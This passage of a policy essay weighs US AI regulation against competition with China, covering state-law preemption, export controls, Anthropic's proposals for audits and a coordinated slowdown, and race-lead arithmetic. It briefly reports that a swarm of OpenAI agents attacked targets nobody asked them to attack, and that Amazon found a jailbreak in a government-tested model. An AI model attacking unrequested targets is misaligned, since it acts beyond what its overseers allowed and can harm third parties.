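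- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard that overrode state ones.
- White House advisers would draft a federal law to replace conflicting state laws, leaving alone those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

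The America First Policy Institute defended the order as promoting innovation that "keeps America ahead of China". But many state laws could have little effect on frontier AI development. In early 2025, for example, California legislators were considering a bill to make insurers report when they used AI to deny health claims. Such a law would not delay OpenAI's next model. The argument applies better to laws like California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, though publishing a plan is a small burden.

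By November 2026 Trump was open to some rules. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Many of the proposed rules would meet his condition about China, because even a 90-day wait would use up less than half of a seven-month lead.

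### The security argument

The argument for regulation starts from something its opponents usually accept:

1. The strongest models would help China if it stole, copied or misused them.
2. Developers do not bear all of the resulting harm, so they may spend too little on protection.
3. Nobody can tell how dangerous a new model is, or how well its safeguards work, without testing it.
4. If the tests find a serious danger, someone needs a legal power to stop the release.

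Anyone who wants export controls on AI models has already accepted part of the case for regulating AI at home. It is hard to argue that a model's weights are too dangerous to send to China but that their owner should be free to decide how well to guard them.

This argument supports security standards and tests of hacking ability, but not rules on hiring software or children's use of chatbots, which need other reasons. Someone can also accept the argument and still doubt that a federal agency would do the work well. The government reportedly tested Fable 5 before its release, and Amazon still found a jailbreak.

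In June 2026 Anthropic called for binding audits of frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compared frontier models with aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed, and developers to meet strong security standards for their models' weights.

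Commerce's export order that month gave the government such a power in practice, but without the tests or the standards. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that the White House might have imposed the "pause" safety experts had long asked for. Anthropic could not sell its best model until officials were satisfied, and it had no published criteria to meet. Officials had justified the order partly by concern about China, but Albergotti thought they might be overreacting in a way that could hurt the United States in its race with China.

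Amodei returned to the subject in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, a newsletter on the AI industry, reports that Amodei wants an agency, or testers it licenses, to check frontier models for dangers to national security, among other things. The government could stop a release or a training run, but only through a defined process, to avoid what Amodei called arbitrary and secretive decisions. Developers would also have to assess models they use only internally, since thieves can steal these as easily as released models. Parekh describes the result as close to "a license to train" and notes that the agency could act even without an imminent danger.

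That is a large power, and Anthropic could probably cope with it more easily than a new competitor could. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and was preparing to sell shares while describing a $30 trillion market. Karpf also wants regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, so his objection applies more to voluntary commitments than to a law. A written procedure would also protect Anthropic's rivals from the kind of order Anthropic received in June.

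Trump himself responded with a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and in October 2026 put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI largely as a security matter. Consultation does not create a power to stop a model's release, which would take an act of Congress or another stretched reading of existing law.

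Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh writes that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, which would still need Trump's signature. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He therefore disagrees with the December 2025 order, although he and Trump both say America must stay ahead of China.

### Denying access in order to slow down

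In its May 2026 policy paper *2028 AI Leadership*, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid squandering their existing advantage. In July Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra called for tighter export controls to extend that lead, but neither he nor the paper proposed slowing AI development. Seth reported him as saying that the company was closing millions of accounts a week that helped Chinese companies distil its models.

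In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He also wrote that the slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead.

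In his slowdown plan, Amodei wanted Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on safety. He also wanted it to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on chips rented abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei (2026) kept both proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

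Some arithmetic shows what denial could add. Suppose American developers are $D$ months of full-speed work from a dangerous level of ability, and Chinese developers are $L$ months behind them. Chinese developers work at a fraction $s$ of American full speed. The most extra time the Americans can take and still arrive first is:

$$E = \frac{D+L}{s} - D$$

If $D$ is 12 months, $L$ is seven and China works at full speed, the Americans gain seven extra months, the length of their lead. They gain the same amount whether they stop for seven months or work more slowly for longer. Seven months is less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. If chip controls slow Chinese work by a quarter, the extra time rises to about 13 months. If China steals the weights of the best American model, $L$ drops to zero, and the Americans gain no extra time if China works at full speed.

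This is the strongest argument for combining a slowdown with export controls and better security. Parrack similarly calls a lead that China can steal or distil "functionally illusory", and suggests using the time gained to secure the laboratories.

Parrack is more optimistic about speed. He estimates that America has nine times China's computing power for AI, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, the American laboratory's research would be about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match its Chinese rival using less than a third of its own computing power and spend the rest on safety, security or customers. Nationally, if China put half its computing power into research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much left over as China.

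These figures depend heavily on the ratio. The Federal Reserve analysis cited earlier implies about five to one, which would make the remainder closer to ten times China's. That margin is still large enough to support Parrack's conclusion. A more serious problem, which he raises himself, is that Beijing might make its companies pool their chips. Four Chinese laboratories working together would have more computing power than an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much as each of them.

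### Would a bigger lead buy caution?

American companies could respond to a bigger lead over China by going faster. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage Amodei wrote in November, which says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that slows down is therefore likely to lose customers to another American company well before a Chinese one catches up. Blocking Chinese access to American models does not reduce that risk. Reducing it would take an agreement among American developers or a law that bound them all, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination need government support to be legal.

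Some evidence suggests that companies will slow down anyway. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September, according to Parekh. Both delays were short and voluntary, and each company could end its own at any time. They show that the lead leaves room for caution, but they don't show that a bigger lead would make companies more cautious.

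Denial may also make an agreement with Beijing harder. China's commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September essay within two days, and Stan summed up its response in a headline as calling the plan a Cold War script. Scholars at Fudan University read an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause as requiring both countries to take part. Each country has a reason to refuse terms that leave it worse off, and a freeze that preserves America's lead would leave China in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that makes second place permanent. He would use the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain limits on both countries.

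Salib and Amodei both see pressure on China as useful, but they would use it differently. A threat helps in bargaining only if Washington will drop it when Beijing agrees to terms. If America keeps its export controls whatever China does, as Amodei's promise to hold "the line" suggests, it has less to offer Beijing.

Distrust extends beyond officials. Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who would rather not build systems that may end his career, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu writes that other companies would build them anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the benefits. One researcher's post is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but American opponents of regulation make the same argument about China, that slowing down wouldn't stop others from building the systems.

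In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei offers too little support for his claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants for America. If Chinese leaders believed such a lead would be permanent, they might take greater risks to prevent it, including more theft.

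The two governments have cooperated in some ways despite the controls. In November Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires much less of either side than a slowdown would, so it is only weak evidence that a larger agreement is possible while America restricts China's access to chips.

### Which decisions did the worry change?

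Politicians can cite China to justify a decision they would have made anyway. One way to check is to ask whether the decision would still have made sense if China had no AI developers.

| Decision | What the China worry did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to ban state AI laws, 2025 | Mostly justified it | Companies already wanted one set of national rules |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Mostly justified it | Trump gave three other reasons, and his main example was a discrimination law |
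| Shorter government access, June 2026 | No clear effect | The change followed industry complaints of overregulation |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Gave legal grounds; effect on the decision unclear | Officials lifted it after Anthropic fixed a filter and made promises about testing |
| Removal of SK Telecom from Project Glasswing, 2026 | Changed it | Officials objected to the carrier's alleged ties to China |
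| Chip rental rule, November 2026 | Changed it | The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and Chinese companies are its main target |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay, November 2026 | Unclear | Amodei cited security and alignment, but no particular threat from China |

Trump and Cruz may well believe that fifty sets of rules would help China, so the China argument is not purely a pretext for overriding state laws. But companies would want relief from differing state laws even if they had no foreign competitors, and OpenAI asked the administration for national rules in March 2025, two months before the House acted.

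Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. The company wanted time to improve the security of its weights, and China is one of the few states able to mount the most sophisticated attacks on them. It also wanted time to improve alignment, so that the model more reliably does what its developers intend, and it would have needed to do that even if China posed no threat.
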